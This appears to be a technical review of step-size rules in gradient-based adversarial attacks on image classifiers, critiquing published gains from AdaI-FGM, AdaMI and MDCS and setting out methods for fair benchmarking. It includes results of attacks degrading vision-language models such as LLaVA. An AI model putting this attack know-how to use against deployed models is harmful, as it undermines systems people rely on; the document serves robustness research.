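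In 2023, Tao and colleagues turned AdaGrad into an attack called AdaI-FGM and tested three versions. The first uses the sum above. The second replaces the sum with a running average in which old gradients slowly fade, as in the optimiser RMSProp. The third divides the whole gradient by the average L1 norm of the gradients so far, so all pixels share one multiplier.

### Adding momentum

AdaMI-FGM, from the same paper, also adds 7% of the image's previous movement to each step. This is much weaker momentum than MI-FGSM uses.

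The AdaMI attack, which Tao and colleagues introduced in 2025, starts from MI-FGSM instead. It keeps the running sum of gradients $m$ and divides each entry by the root of a running average of its squares:

$$v_{t,i} = \beta\, v_{t-1,i} + (1-\beta)\, m_{t,i}^2, \qquad x_{t+1,i} = \Pi\left(x_{t,i} + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{t}}\,\frac{m_{t,i}}{\sqrt{v_{t,i}}}\right).$$

The setting $\beta$ controls how long old values count. When $\beta = 0$, the fraction is the sign of $m_{t,i}$, which gives MI-FGSM with steps that shrink as $1/\sqrt{t}$.

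Adam, a very common optimiser for training neural networks, differs from AdaMI mainly in that its denominator averages squared gradients instead of squared momentum. AdaBelief, a variant of Adam, averages the squared difference between each gradient and the running average of gradients, so it changes a pixel in larger steps when the pixel's gradient is steady and in smaller steps when it is erratic. Other researchers have based attacks on both Adam and AdaBelief. Tao and colleagues tested AdaMI-G, a relative of Adam that combines AdaMI's momentum with squared gradients in the denominator.

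Because Adam's running average forgets old gradients, a pixel's multiplier can rise again, and this breaks the standard convergence proof. AMSGrad, a later optimiser, repairs the proof by never letting the denominator fall. Tao and colleagues borrowed this idea in 2026 for MDCS, whose name stands for monotonically decreasing coordinate-wise step sizes. Once a pixel's multiplier has dropped below its starting value of 1, the pixel moves by

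$$\alpha\,\frac{m_{t,i}}{\max_{j\le t}|m_{j,i}|}.$$

It therefore takes a full step $\alpha$ whenever its momentum is the largest so far, and a shorter step otherwise.

Zhu's Gradient Relevance Attack uses a simpler rule, called the decay indicator. Each time the sign of a pixel's accumulated gradient changes, the attack multiplies that pixel's step size by 0.94, and the step size never increases.

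The table shows a single pixel whose normalised gradients are 2, 2, −1 and −4. With a decay factor of 1, its momentum is 2, 4, 3 and −1. Steps are given as multiples of the base step, before projection.

| Rule | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| AdaGrad | 1 | 0.71 | −0.33 | −0.80 | 0.57 |
| MI-FGSM | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
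| MI-FGSM with the decay indicator | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.94 | 2.06 |
| AdaMI with $\beta = 0.5$ | 1.41 | 0.94 | 0.58 | −0.22 | 2.71 |
| MDCS | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 2.50 |

At the fourth step the momentum is only slightly negative, but MI-FGSM moves the pixel back by a full step. AdaMI and MDCS move it back by about a quarter of a step, so a weak reversal undoes much less of the earlier progress. The decay indicator has little effect here because it depends on the number of reversals, not their strength.

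### What the convergence theorems prove

All three papers by Tao and colleagues prove that their attack converges. If $x^*$ is the image with the highest loss within the budget and $\bar{x}_T$ is the average of all the images the attack passes through, then MDCS satisfies

$$J(x^*) - J(\bar{x}_T) \le O\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{T}}\right).$$

The bounds for AdaMI-FGM and AdaMI replace $1/\sqrt{T}$ with a sum over pixels of the size of their past gradients or momentum, divided by $T$. The new term can be smaller when most of the gradient or momentum entries are close to zero.

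The theorems all assume that the loss is concave within the budget, but even the simplest classifier, logistic regression, has a convex loss, $\log(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is a weighted sum of the pixels. Its maximum is at a corner of the allowed region, which I-FGSM with the default step reaches exactly (apart from clipping at black and white). AdaGrad with the same base step always stops short of that corner because every step after the first is shorter than $\alpha$.

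The attack in the theorems also differs from the one tested. The theorems bound the loss of the average image, but the tested attack returns the last image. The MDCS theorem also uses a base step that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{t}$, while the base step is constant in the experiments.

The guarantee is also weak after ten iterations. Raising $T$ from ten to forty only halves $1/\sqrt{T}$, and the constant in front of it grows with the number of pixels. The AdaMI and MDCS proofs also produce a term proportional to $1/(1-\lambda)^2$, where $\lambda$ controls how quickly the momentum factor fades. The experiments used $\lambda = 0.999$, which makes this factor one million.

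In the 2023 tests, AdaMI-FGM raised the surrogate's loss faster than MI-FGSM, but its adversarial examples transferred worse to every adversarially trained victim model. Tao and colleagues concluded that solving the optimisation problem accurately doesn't necessarily improve transfer, and they blamed the loss function.

The 2025 tests on three surrogates at once show a similar gap between white-box and transfer gains. Replacing MI-FGSM with AdaMI raised white-box success on Inception-ResNet v2 from 93.1% to 96.2%, but raised transfer success on ResNet-101 only from 32.2% to 32.5%.

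### The published gains

The first table gives the 2023 results in per cent, with Inception v3 as the surrogate, a budget of 16 and ten iterations. The last column gives the average result across three adversarially trained victim models.

| Attack | White-box | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 | ResNet-101 | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 100.0 | 21.2 | 19.3 | 16.9 | 4.4 |
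| AdaI-FGM, sum of squares | 99.9 | 45.7 | 42.9 | 34.2 | 8.0 |
| AdaI-FGM, running average | 99.7 | 43.1 | 42.1 | 34.3 | 8.3 |
| AdaI-FGM, one multiplier for all pixels | 99.9 | 42.3 | 39.4 | 30.9 | 9.3 |
| MI-FGSM | 100.0 | 44.0 | 40.8 | 35.1 | 11.0 |
| AdaMI-FGM | 99.9 | 46.2 | 42.2 | 34.4 | 7.7 |

AdaI-FGM about doubled the transfer success of I-FGSM and nearly matched MI-FGSM on ordinary victims, with almost no loss of white-box success. The version with one multiplier for all pixels achieved most of the same gain, so separate multipliers can't be the main cause of the improvement. That version also did better than the other two on the adversarially trained victims.

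The small amount of momentum in AdaMI-FGM barely improved on AdaI-FGM. Across four surrogates, AdaMI-FGM beat MI-FGSM in six of twelve transfers to ordinary victims but did worse in all twelve transfers to adversarially trained ones. Tao and colleagues say it did worse because success against adversarially trained victims requires solving the min-max problem of adversarial training. That problem describes how a defender trains a model, so it isn't clear how an attacker could use it. A simpler explanation is that AdaMI-FGM took long steps, which tend to work better on ordinary victims than on defended ones.

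In 2026, Tao and colleagues added MDCS to MI-FGSM and to MEF, a stronger attack that averages gradients from sampled nearby images. The next table shows their results. The surrogate was ResNet-50, the budget was 16, and each attack ran for ten iterations. ViT-B and PiT-B are vision transformers.

| Model | MI-FGSM | with MDCS | MEF | with MDCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (white-box) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.3 | 100.0 |
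| VGG-16 | 59.4 | 67.2 | 94.9 | 96.4 |
| MobileNet v2 | 53.1 | 60.3 | 94.4 | 95.5 |
| Inception v3 | 36.3 | 41.3 | 91.2 | 93.4 |
| ViT-B | 12.5 | 13.4 | 65.3 | 58.7 |
| PiT-B | 23.1 | 23.3 | 81.1 | 78.8 |

MDCS helped MI-FGSM most on the convolutional networks, which are the victims most like the surrogate. With MEF, it raised success on the surrogate and all three convolutional victims but lowered it by 6.6 points on ViT-B. This looks like overfitting to a family of networks. But with VGG-16 as the surrogate, MDCS raised MEF's success on ViT-B from 31.9% to 34.8%.

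The gain over MI-FGSM also depended on the surrogate. Across six victims, including a hybrid transformer called Visformer, the gain averaged 4.2 points with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and 4.6 with ViT-B, but only 1.6 with VGG-16. On three adversarially trained victims, it averaged 1.6 points with ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

White-box success on ImageNet classifiers was too close to 100% to compare these rules. Models that answer questions about images leave attacks more room to improve. On PrismVLM, MI-FGSM lowered the share of correct answers from 56.9% to 26.0%, MDCS to 22.8% and AdaMI to 21.5%. On LLaVA-1.5, MI-FGSM and MDCS both lowered it from 47.3% to 20.9%, and AdaMI to 18.5%. Adaptation can therefore strengthen a white-box attack, although the steps were unequal in these comparisons too.

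### How much of the gain comes from longer steps

For AdaI-FGM, Tao and colleagues chose the base step from seven values between $1/128$ and $1/2$, but they left I-FGSM's step at its default. For the version that uses the sum of squares, they chose $1/16$, or 0.0625. This value can't be on the scale from 0 to 255, because ten steps would then change each pixel by at most 0.625.

A step size of 0.0625 is 15.9 grey levels on the scale from 0 to 1. This is ten times the default step of 1.6 and almost the whole budget, so the first step would be practically the same as FGSM. On the scale from −1 to 1, often used with Inception networks, it is 8.0 grey levels, or five times the default. For a pixel whose gradient keeps the same size, the total step length is therefore 5.0 or 2.5 times that of I-FGSM.

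The running-average version seems to use a much shorter base step of $1/128$, but its average starts at zero and gives the first gradient a weight of only 0.001. Dividing by the square root of that weight makes the first step 31.6 times the base step, unless the gradient is so small that the constant added to the denominator matters. That first step is two to four times the budget, depending on the pixel scale, so projection shortens it to the budget, which makes it the same as an FGSM step.

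The same paper's results for HBI-FGSM may show what a longer sign step would have done. HBI-FGSM adds 7% of the previous movement to each I-FGSM step, and it raised the transfer rate from 21.2% to 32.3% for attacks made on Inception v3 and tested on Inception v4. With a step of 1.6, the extra movement could lengthen each step to at most 1.72, which seems far too little to explain a gain of 11 points. HBI-FGSM may have used AdaI-FGM's longer base step. If so, longer steps account for much of AdaI-FGM's advantage, but not all.

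Two years later, Tao and colleagues tested the same AdaGrad update with a base step of $\epsilon/10$, the default for I-FGSM. The table compares this result with the others, using a ResNet surrogate and an Inception v3 victim. Success rates are in per cent.

| Attack | Baseline | Surrogate | Budget | Base step compared with the baseline's | Success, baseline → attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaI-FGM (AdaGrad), 2023 | I-FGSM | ResNet-101 | 16 | 5 or 10 times | 30.2 → 57.8 |
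| AdaGrad, 2025 | I-FGSM | ResNet-34 | 8 | equal | 20.6 → 21.4 |
| MDCS, 2026 | MI-FGSM | ResNet-50 | 16 | 2 to 4 times | 36.3 → 41.3 |
| AdaMI, 2025 | MI-FGSM | ResNet-34 | 8 | equal | 36.8 → 38.4 |

AdaGrad beat I-FGSM by 27.6 points in 2023 but by 0.8 in 2025, although its updates were almost identical. The budget and surrogate changed along with the base step, so the step size may not explain the whole difference. But if adaptation were the main cause of the 2023 gain, most of that gain should have remained after the base step changed.

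The 2025 test may be slightly unfair to AdaGrad. With equal base steps, AdaGrad's total step length can't exceed I-FGSM's, and it is half as long when the gradient has constant size. AdaGrad still averaged 12.6% on six victims, compared with 12.0% for I-FGSM. These averages exclude one victim because the paper labels identical results for MI-FGSM and AdaMI as DenseNet-121 in one table and VGG-16 in another. The small gain is modest evidence that adaptation itself helps. A fairer test would give both attacks the same total step length, which means doubling AdaGrad's base step for a gradient of constant size.

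AdaMI can also cover different distances with the same base step. Its running average starts at zero too, so the first step is $\alpha/\sqrt{1-\beta}$, which is 3.2 times the base step at $\beta=0.9$ and 10 times at $\beta=0.99$. If a pixel's gradient never changes, raising $\beta$ from 0 to 0.9 increases the pixel's total step length from 0.50 to 1.23.

Tao and colleagues chose $\beta$ by grid search, which also tuned how far the pixels could move. AdaMI's average success rate on the same six victims was 25.1%, compared with 23.6% for MI-FGSM, but it changed the images more visibly, with a Fréchet Inception Distance of 34.6 against 30.3. The gains varied when they applied the same method to stronger attacks. On Inception v3, success rose from 48.4% to 49.0% for VMI-FGSM, which corrects each gradient using samples from nearby images, and from 62.8% to 64.5% for NCS, the strongest baseline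 they tested.

For MDCS, Tao and colleagues multiplied the default step by a factor $\gamma$ between 2 and 4, again chosen by grid search. With a budget of 16 and ten iterations, this gives steps of 3.2 to 6.4, while the MI-FGSM step stayed at 1.6. In their ablation on Inception v3, which varied $\gamma$ from 0.25 to 10, success rose with $\gamma$ and levelled off at about 47% once $\gamma$ exceeded 2. At $\gamma=1$, the only value that gives both attacks the same base step, MDCS was still below its best success rate.

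The 47% plateau is also higher than the 41.3% in the main results for the same surrogate and victim, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Running MI-FGSM with steps of 3.2 to 6.4 would show how much of the MDCS gain comes from adaptation.

Some evidence suggests that MI-FGSM would gain less than I-FGSM from such tuning. Zhang, Yao and Wang (2024), in *Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability*, compared the usual settings with the best ones they found for each attack. Average transfer from VGG-16 rose from 36.1% to 51.6% for I-FGSM, but only from 55.6% to 56.7% for MI-FGSM. Slightly longer steps also helped several momentum attacks, but the study tested none longer than 1.2 times the default, so its results don't show how MI-FGSM would perform at two to four times. The paper asks researchers to pay more attention to such overlooked differences in settings when comparing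 attacks.

Stronger evidence for MDCS comes from image-text retrieval, where a model picks the caption that best fits an image or the image that best fits a caption. With a version of the CLIP model as the surrogate, an attack called SA-AET had a 25.2% success rate at making another model, TCL, pick a wrong caption. Adding MDCS raised the rate to 33.4%. All the attacks used a budget of 8 and ten steps of 2, so longer base steps can't explain this gain. Momentum might explain some of it, because SA-AET normally uses PGD, whereas all the MDCS algorithms printed in the paper include momentum.

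Longer steps can also make an attack look more stable as the number of iterations grows. In the 2023 comparison, I-FGSM's step shrank with each increase in $T$, but the base step of AdaI-FGM did not depend on $T$. The MDCS base step also shrinks, but for a pixel whose momentum keeps growing, the steps still add up to two to four times the budget, which leaves room to recover from reversals. The 2025 paper attributes MI-FGSM's occasional lead over AdaMI at small $T$ to MI-FGSM's longer steps.

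### Shrinking the step after reversals

The decay indicator avoids the problem of a longer base step, since it starts at the default step of 1.6 and can only shorten it. Zhu designed it after finding that five attacks changed pixels by an average of only 10 to 11, although the budget was 16. More than 95% of pixel values were still changing from one iteration to the next, so pixels stopping early couldn't explain the small average change. Frequent sign changes were the more likely cause.

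But these averages also suggest the indicator usually has a small effect. An average change of 10.5 after ten steps of 1.6 means the average pixel took at most 1.7 steps against its main direction. Each such step can cause two reversals, one when the pixel leaves its main direction and one when it returns, so there were at most about 3.4 reversals per pixel. Each reversal multiplies the step size by 0.94, so the average final step was at least 1.3. Even a pixel that reversed at every iteration would finish with a step of 0.92.

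Zhu tested multipliers from 0.5 to 1.0, where 1.0 means no decay, and found that values around 0.94 worked well on both ordinary and defended victim models. Across the whole range, the plotted averages vary by at most about five points on ordinary models and two on adversarially trained ones.

The full attack gained far more than that over VMI-FGSM. From Inception v3 to Inception v4, it succeeded on 87.1% of images, compared with 71.7% for VMI-FGSM. On an adversarially trained Inception v3, the figures were 58.8% and 32.8%. Its white-box success was 99.9%. Both attacks sample 20 nearby images per iteration, but Zhu's attack samples from a wider region and gives the gradients at those images more weight when they disagree with the gradient at the current image. These differences probably account for most of the gain.

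### Falling multipliers and rising steps

An attack can use both MDCS and the increasing schedule of Zhang and colleagues, because MDCS restricts a pixel's multiplier, while the schedule sets the distance the pixel moves. Suppose a pixel's momentum is 1, 2 and 3 in the first three iterations. MDCS gives it multipliers of $\alpha$, $\alpha/2$ and $\alpha/3$, so the pixel moves by $\alpha$ each time. If the base step rises from 1 to 1.5 and then 2, the pixel moves farther each time, but its multipliers still fall, from 1 to 0.75 and then 0.67.

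Both methods also limit the influence of late gradients. Zhang and colleagues argue that models differ more in the features they respond to as the image moves away from the original, so late gradients transfer less well. Because their attack averages its gradients, one late gradient rarely changes a pixel's direction. In MDCS, late gradients that oppose the earlier ones shrink the momentum, so the pixel moves less.

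It is still unclear whether step lengths should decrease or increase over the iterations. In the 2024 paper, Zhang and colleagues tested four schedules on seven attacks, keeping the total step length at 1. The paper describes the steps as increasing, but its printed formulas make them decrease. The table shows average success rates, in per cent, for attacks transferred from VGG-16. The PI-FGSM attack takes the part of a step that projection cuts off and applies it to neighbouring pixels.

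| Schedule | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM | PI-FGSM | VMI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 36.1 | 55.6 | 60.2 | 69.5 |
| Logarithmic | 35.9 | 56.9 | 60.8 | 73.9 |
| Linear | 35.7 | 56.4 | 61.2 | 70.3 |
| Exponential | 37.8 | 59.9 | 52.1 | 71.1 |
| Power of $1/t$ | 38.4 | 57.7 | 56.1 | 69.7 |

If the formulas are right, decreasing steps improved MI-FGSM by 0.8 to 4.3 points without increasing the total distance. The exponential schedule improved MI-FGSM the most but worsened PI-FGSM by 8.1 points, so no schedule was best for every attack.

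The same paper also measures the effect of the schedule separately from that of the second image, which Zhang and colleagues used with their increasing steps. With I-FGSM and a constant step, the second image raised transfer success from 36.1% to 48.9%. Adding the logarithmic schedule raised it further to 50.6%, but the linear and exponential schedules lowered it to 40.9% and 39.3%. With MI-FGSM, the second image alone added only 0.5 points, and the same three schedules added another 4.6 to 5.4 points. The effect of a schedule therefore depends on how the attack combines its gradients.

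An experiment could reconcile the two approaches by testing falling, constant and rising steps, with and without a second image, while keeping momentum and total step length the same. If rising steps help only with a second image, their benefit comes from collecting gradients near the original image. Adding the MDCS multiplier to each version would then show whether it still helps when the pixels can move equally far.

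## Running a fair comparison of step-size rules

In many published comparisons, including those for AdaI-FGM and MDCS, researchers tuned the new rule's step size but left the old rule's at its default. A tester can avoid this with existing methods and little extra computation. Several benchmarks of whole attacks already follow most of the necessary steps, although they weren't designed to compare step sizes.

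### The budget, the images and the definition of success

A tester should choose the perturbation budget first, because the best step size depends on it. The tester should use the same budget for every rule and express the budget and all step sizes on the same pixel scale.

Researchers don't agree on a perturbation budget. Wang and colleagues (2026) use 16/255 for every attack in their benchmark. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) object that tests of black-box attacks still rely on large budgets and undefended victim models. They use 4/255, which RobustBench recommends for ImageNet, and attack strong defences from its ranking. LGV, one of the strongest transfer attacks they tested, collects surrogate models while fine-tuning a network at a high learning rate. Its success rate was 87.4% on an undefended model but 2.2% on one with a defence from 2020.

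*Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also uses 4/255 for untargeted attacks. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) uses 8/255 for TA-Bench, a benchmark of more than 30 transfer attacks. The table gives their settings on a 0 to 255 scale.

| Source | Budget | Step size | Iterations | Total step length |
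|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, untargeted | 16 | 1.6 | 10 | 1 |
| Wang and colleagues, targeted | 16 | 1.6 | 300 | 30 |
| Li and colleagues | 8 | 1 | 100 | 12.5 |
| Zheng and colleagues, most attacks | 4 | 2 | 200 | 100 |
| Zheng and colleagues, MI-FGSM and two others | 4 | 2 | 10 | 5 |

The 200 iterations fit DRAP, the attack that Zheng and colleagues propose, which has 200 surrogates and updates the image on one of them at a time. Zheng and colleagues stop MI-FGSM and two other attacks after ten iterations because longer runs made these attacks worse. The setting is very coarse for a study of step sizes, because with a budget of 4 and steps of 2, a sign attack that starts from the clean image can change a pixel only by −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4, apart from clipping at black and white.

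Rankings can reverse between such settings. The RAP attack looks for regions where the loss stays high under small changes to the image. In the 2026 benchmark, it beat MI-FGSM by an average of 53.6% to 38.3%. On the ordinary convolutional models that Zheng and colleagues attacked, it lost by 45.2% to 55.1%, although it ran for 400 iterations and MI-FGSM for ten. The surrogates also differed, so the step sizes and iterations may not explain the reversal, but a single setting from either benchmark isn't enough to rank the two attacks. Testing at two budgets, such as 4 and 16, and tuning separately at each would show how much the ranking depends on the budget.

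The choice of test images also affects the measured success rate. *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested 23 attacks against 11 defences. PGD had a success rate of 22.1% on one adversarially trained model, but that model already misclassified 22.2% of the clean images, so the attack had no measurable effect. Testers can avoid this problem by using only images that every victim model classifies correctly, as Li and colleagues did. If that leaves too few images, they should report the clean error rate beside the success rate.

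Victims should also process the images as they would in normal use. Many networks resize and crop an image before classifying it, but attackers often skip this step in tests. When Li and colleagues restored it, the victims' average accuracy on I-FGSM images rose from 86.2% to 87.8%, a change of 1.6 points, which is as large as some gains that papers attribute to a better step-size rule.

Finally, all the rules should run in the same code, with the same loss, starting point and surrogates. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of white-box attacks, including several of Auto-PGD. On ImageNet, under an L-infinity limit, one implementation scored 97.0% on the benchmark's main measure, and another, with a different default loss, scored 39.1%. A gap that large would hide any effect of the step size.

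### Equal tuning on separate images and victims

Every rule, including plain I-FGSM, should get the same number of tuning trials. A trial is one run of the attack on the validation images with one choice of settings. With twelve trials, a tester can try twelve step sizes for a fixed rule, or twelve pairs of values for a rule with a base step and a decay factor. If the second rule got twelve trials for each of its two settings, it would have more chances to do well by luck.

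The search should cover the same range of distances for each rule, conveniently measured as total step length. For ten iterations at a budget of 16, totals from 0.5 to 10 times the budget correspond to sign steps from 0.8 to 16. If a rule uses a scaling factor instead, the tester can measure the average step on a few images and convert the factor to a total length. If the best value for any rule is at an end of the range, the tester should extend the range and run further trials for all the rules.

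Twelve trials of a ten-step attack on 500 images take 60,000 gradient computations with one surrogate. Most laboratories can easily run that many, so it's hard to justify leaving the baseline at its default settings.

Cinà and colleagues instead ran nearly all the attacks with their default settings. That is sensible for a benchmark of what users get from a software library, but a tester studying step sizes needs to examine the default step too.

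Tuning a step size on the test images exaggerates its success rate. Suppose ten step sizes are equally good, and any two of them give different outcomes on 100 of 1,000 images. The difference between two measured success rates then has a standard deviation of 1 point. If the errors are otherwise independent, the best of the ten will exceed their average by about 1.1 points through luck alone, an advantage that a baseline with a single untuned step size doesn't have.

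Li and colleagues tuned on 500 images that they didn't use for testing. Drawing new images can also help authors who tune nothing. Many papers develop and test their attacks on the same 1,000 images from the 2017 competition, so the settings that other authors take from them may already suit those images.

The victims used for tuning also need to be separate from those used for testing, because a step size chosen for its success on a victim uses information that a transfer attacker wouldn't have. Li and colleagues tuned the attacks with ten models, then tested them on those and 15 others. The main conclusions held on the new victims, although a different attack had the best single result.

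The validation victims should include both ordinary and adversarially trained models, because long steps often suit ordinary models and short steps often suit adversarially trained ones. The tester must then choose either one step size for all victims or one for each kind. Choosing one for each kind assumes that the attacker knows whether the victim was adversarially trained. This assumption may be realistic, but the tester should state it in the paper.

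Strong defences also make step-size rules hard to compare, because a test in which every rule fails can't rank them. With a perturbation limit of 4/255 and an ordinary surrogate, Djilani and colleagues found that MI-FGSM fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on only 1.7% of images. On a test set of 1,000, that is 17 images, and a rule with a success rate a quarter higher would fool the model on about four more.

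An adversarially trained surrogate raised the success of one attack on a strongly defended transformer from 0.5% to 8.2%. But across attacks on an undefended ResNet-50, robust surrogates lowered success by an average of 35 percentage points. The tester should therefore choose the surrogate based on the victim models and run every step-size rule on it.

### Gradients and iterations

Two attacks with ten iterations can require very different amounts of computation. Liu and Wang (2025), in *Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability*, propose averaging the gradient over shifted copies of the perturbation. Using every shift of up to $k$ pixels in each direction takes $(2k+1)^2$ gradients per iteration, or 9 for $k=1$ and 169 for $k=6$. The running time rose from 0.07 seconds per image without shifts to 13.07 seconds with $k=6$, so they use a random sample of the shifts.

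A fair comparison should count gradient computations on each surrogate, including those for restarts and extra copies of the image. Cinà and colleagues count both forward passes, which compute a model's output, and backward passes, which compute the gradient. They allow 2,000 passes per image, enough for 1,000 ordinary iterations. In a test that limited the sum of the pixel changes, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% with one random start but about 26% with five, because the restarts used up the allowed passes.

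Most step-size rules add almost nothing to this count. AdaGrad and MDCS reuse the gradient the attack already computed, and Auto-PGD reuses the loss. Comparisons can be unfair when a paper introduces a step-size rule together with sampling or extra surrogates. DRAP, for example, used 200 surrogates, while the attacks it was compared with used five. Its gains can't be attributed to its search for flat regions without a test that gives the other attacks the same surrogates.

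Unequal sampling has led researchers to conclude wrongly that variance tuning, the method behind VMI-FGSM, outperforms the older method of random resizing. Zhao and colleagues compared the two using attacks made on Inception v3 and tested on ResNet-50. Variance tuning with 20 copies of the image succeeded on 68.6% of images, and resizing with one copy succeeded on 65.4%. Resizing with 20 copies reached 76.5%.

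Li and colleagues found the same problem with three attacks, one of them variance tuning. For each attack, they built a simple baseline that used the same kind of random changes to the image and the same number of gradients, but left out the attack's own idea. Each baseline transferred better than the corresponding attack.

The computation an attack needs also depends on how many iterations it runs, so the tester should report success at several iteration counts, such as 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Zhao and colleagues recommend plotting success against iteration count because a single count can be too small for one attack and too large for another. In their tests, three momentum attacks reached their highest transfer success within ten iterations and sometimes got worse afterwards, while other kinds of attack needed more iterations.

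Djilani and colleagues found no such decline. When they ran MI-FGSM for five times as many iterations, success rose from 88.8% to 93.8% on an ordinary ResNet-50 and from 10.5% to 12.7% on an adversarially trained one. They call the effect of more iterations negligible, but a study of step sizes shouldn't ignore the second increase, which is a relative gain of a fifth and, with 5,000 test images, more than three times its standard error.

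The two results may differ because the step size changed with the number of iterations. To separate the effects of step size and iteration count, the tester should retune the step size at each count. A second curve, with the step size held constant, would show the effect of the extra iterations alone. Each point needs its own run if the rule depends on the planned number of iterations, as the default step and Auto-PGD do.

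### White-box and transfer success on one plot

Comparing rules at a single step size can be unfair, because that size may be close to optimal for one rule and far from it for another. A better report plots success against total step length for each rule, with separate lines for white-box and transfer success. The tester marks the setting chosen on the validation data and uses it for the main comparison, since choosing the highest point on the test curve would mean tuning on the test images.

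A fixed rule and an adaptive rule may reach the same peak success rate, but if the adaptive rule stays close to that peak over a much wider range of settings, it is still worth using when tuning is impossible. Auto-PGD has this kind of advantage in white-box tests.

White-box and transfer success should be reported separately. In the 2026 benchmark, each attack's average includes the surrogate, and FGSM leads I-FGSM by 2.6 points (30.3% to 27.7%). Without the surrogate, FGSM leads by 7 points (28.7% to 21.7%). Including the surrogate hides much of I-FGSM's weakness on other models, because I-FGSM's success rate on the surrogate was twice that of FGSM.

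The tester should also average results separately for ordinary and adversarially trained victim models. When white-box success is close to 100% at every step size, they can add a defended surrogate.

The report should also give the mean and root-mean-square change per pixel. Zhao and colleagues compared attacks under the same L-infinity limit using five measures of visibility, and almost all the transfer attacks changed images more noticeably than PGD did. A rule may transfer better simply because it uses more of its budget. That can still be useful, but a longer fixed step might have the same effect.

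### Separating adaptation from distance

Tuning the rules equally shows which one works better. To find out whether an adaptive rule works better because it adapts, the tester also needs to remove one part of it at a time.

The tester first runs the adaptive attack and records how far it moves every image at each iteration, before projection. These records provide three controls:

1. A fixed step with the same total step length. If the adaptive steps add up to 2.5 times a budget of 16 over ten iterations, the fixed step is 4.
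2. A schedule of the average adaptive step at each iteration, the same for all images.
3. The recorded steps shuffled between images, as in the test suggested for APAA's generators.

The results divide the gain into parts. The success rates in this example are invented.

| Attack | Transfer success (%) | Added to the attack above | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, default step | 36 | – | – |
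| Fixed, same total step length | 41 | distance | 5 |
| Schedule of average steps | 42 | change over time | 1 |
| Shuffled steps | 42 | variation between images | 0 |
| Adaptive rule | 44 | match between step and image | 2 |

Here the adaptive rule beats the default by 8 points, but only 2 of those points come from adapting the step size to each image. If a paper reported only the first and last rows, readers would attribute all 8 points to adaptation.

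For a rule that gives every pixel its own step size, the tester can also shuffle the step sizes among the pixels of each image while keeping each pixel's direction. If success doesn't fall, it didn't matter which pixels got the larger steps. The equivalent test for Auto-PGD is to halve the step on each image at the iterations where Auto-PGD halved it on another image.

Controls must keep the rest of the attack the same, especially the momentum and the sampling. For example, a sign attack is a poor control for a scaled gradient because it also changes the direction of the step. The tester should keep the scaled gradient and change only its overall length. The finished perturbations are also worth comparing.

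The comparison needs a tuned fixed step as well as the control with the same total step length. An adaptive rule might choose too large a total length, and a fixed step matched to it would then do badly too. The adaptive rule has to beat the best fixed step to be useful, and also the controls before anyone can attribute its success to adaptation.

A gain that passes these tests should then be checked in a stronger attack. Li and colleagues found that adding NAA, an attack on a network's internal features, to I-FGSM lowered the victim models' average accuracy from 91.6% to 72.7%. Adding it to an attack that already combined momentum with several random changes to the image made almost no difference: accuracy was 42.4% without NAA and 42.6% with it. In the same strong attack, three forms of momentum differed by less than 0.1 percentage points. A step-size rule that helps plain I-FGSM could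 lose its advantage in the same way.

### Combining attacks in white-box tests but not in transfer tests

In a white-box robustness test, the tester should run several attacks with different step sizes and, as AutoAttack does, count the model as wrong on an image if any of them succeeds, because an additional attack can only bring the result closer to the true worst case.

Cinà and colleagues built their main measure around this idea. For each image, they take the smallest successful perturbation that any of their attacks found. This gives an estimate of the best possible attack, and they score each real attack by how close it comes:

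$$\text{optimality} = \frac{\rho_0\,\epsilon_0 - A}{\rho_0\,\epsilon_0 - A_*}.$$

Here $\rho_0$ is the model's accuracy on clean images, and $\epsilon_0$ is the budget at which the combined attack fools the model on every image. $A$ is the area under the curve of accuracy against budget for the attack being evaluated, up to $\epsilon_0$, and $A_*$ is the same area for the combined attack.

For example, suppose a model classifies four images correctly, and the smallest known perturbations that fool it are 2, 4, 6 and 8. Then $\epsilon_0$ is 8 and $A_*$ is the average, 5. An attack needs 2, 5 and 7 on the first three images and fails on the fourth within a budget of 8, so its area is $(2+5+7+8)/4 = 5.5$. Its optimality is $(8-5.5)/(8-5)$, or 83%.

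This measure covers all budgets up to $\epsilon_0$, so a rule that suits only one budget is less likely to score well. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) recommends choosing attacks for robustness tests by their score on this measure, averaged over different models.

None of the attacks reached 100%, which supports combining them. Cinà and colleagues also observe that no top-ranked attack uses a fixed step size, and they take this to confirm that reducing the step during the attack helps. This evidence is weaker than it seems because the attacks differ in much more than their step sizes. Under the L-infinity limit on ImageNet, the basic iterative method (another name for I-FGSM) scored 98.0% and untargeted Auto-PGD scored 97.0%. On CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD scored higher, at 97.5% against 94.6%.

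Combining attacks in this way would be wrong in a transfer test. The attacker has to submit an image without knowing how the victim model will respond, so they can't try several and keep the one that works. Suppose two step-size rules each succeed on 40% of images, including 5% of all images on which the other fails. Counting an image whenever either rule succeeds gives 45%, but an attacker who had to pick one rule would still succeed on only 40%.

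The tester must fix the whole attack before running any victim model on the test images. This includes the step size, the number of iterations and the rule for choosing which image to return. The attack may return its last image or the one with the highest loss on the surrogate. It may not return whichever image fools the victim, because finding that image requires querying the victim, and an attacker who can do that is stronger than the one being tested.

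Choosing the best step size separately for each victim model still gives the attack some information about that model. This usually helps less than choosing a step size for each image, but many differences between step-size rules are also small, so it can affect the comparison.

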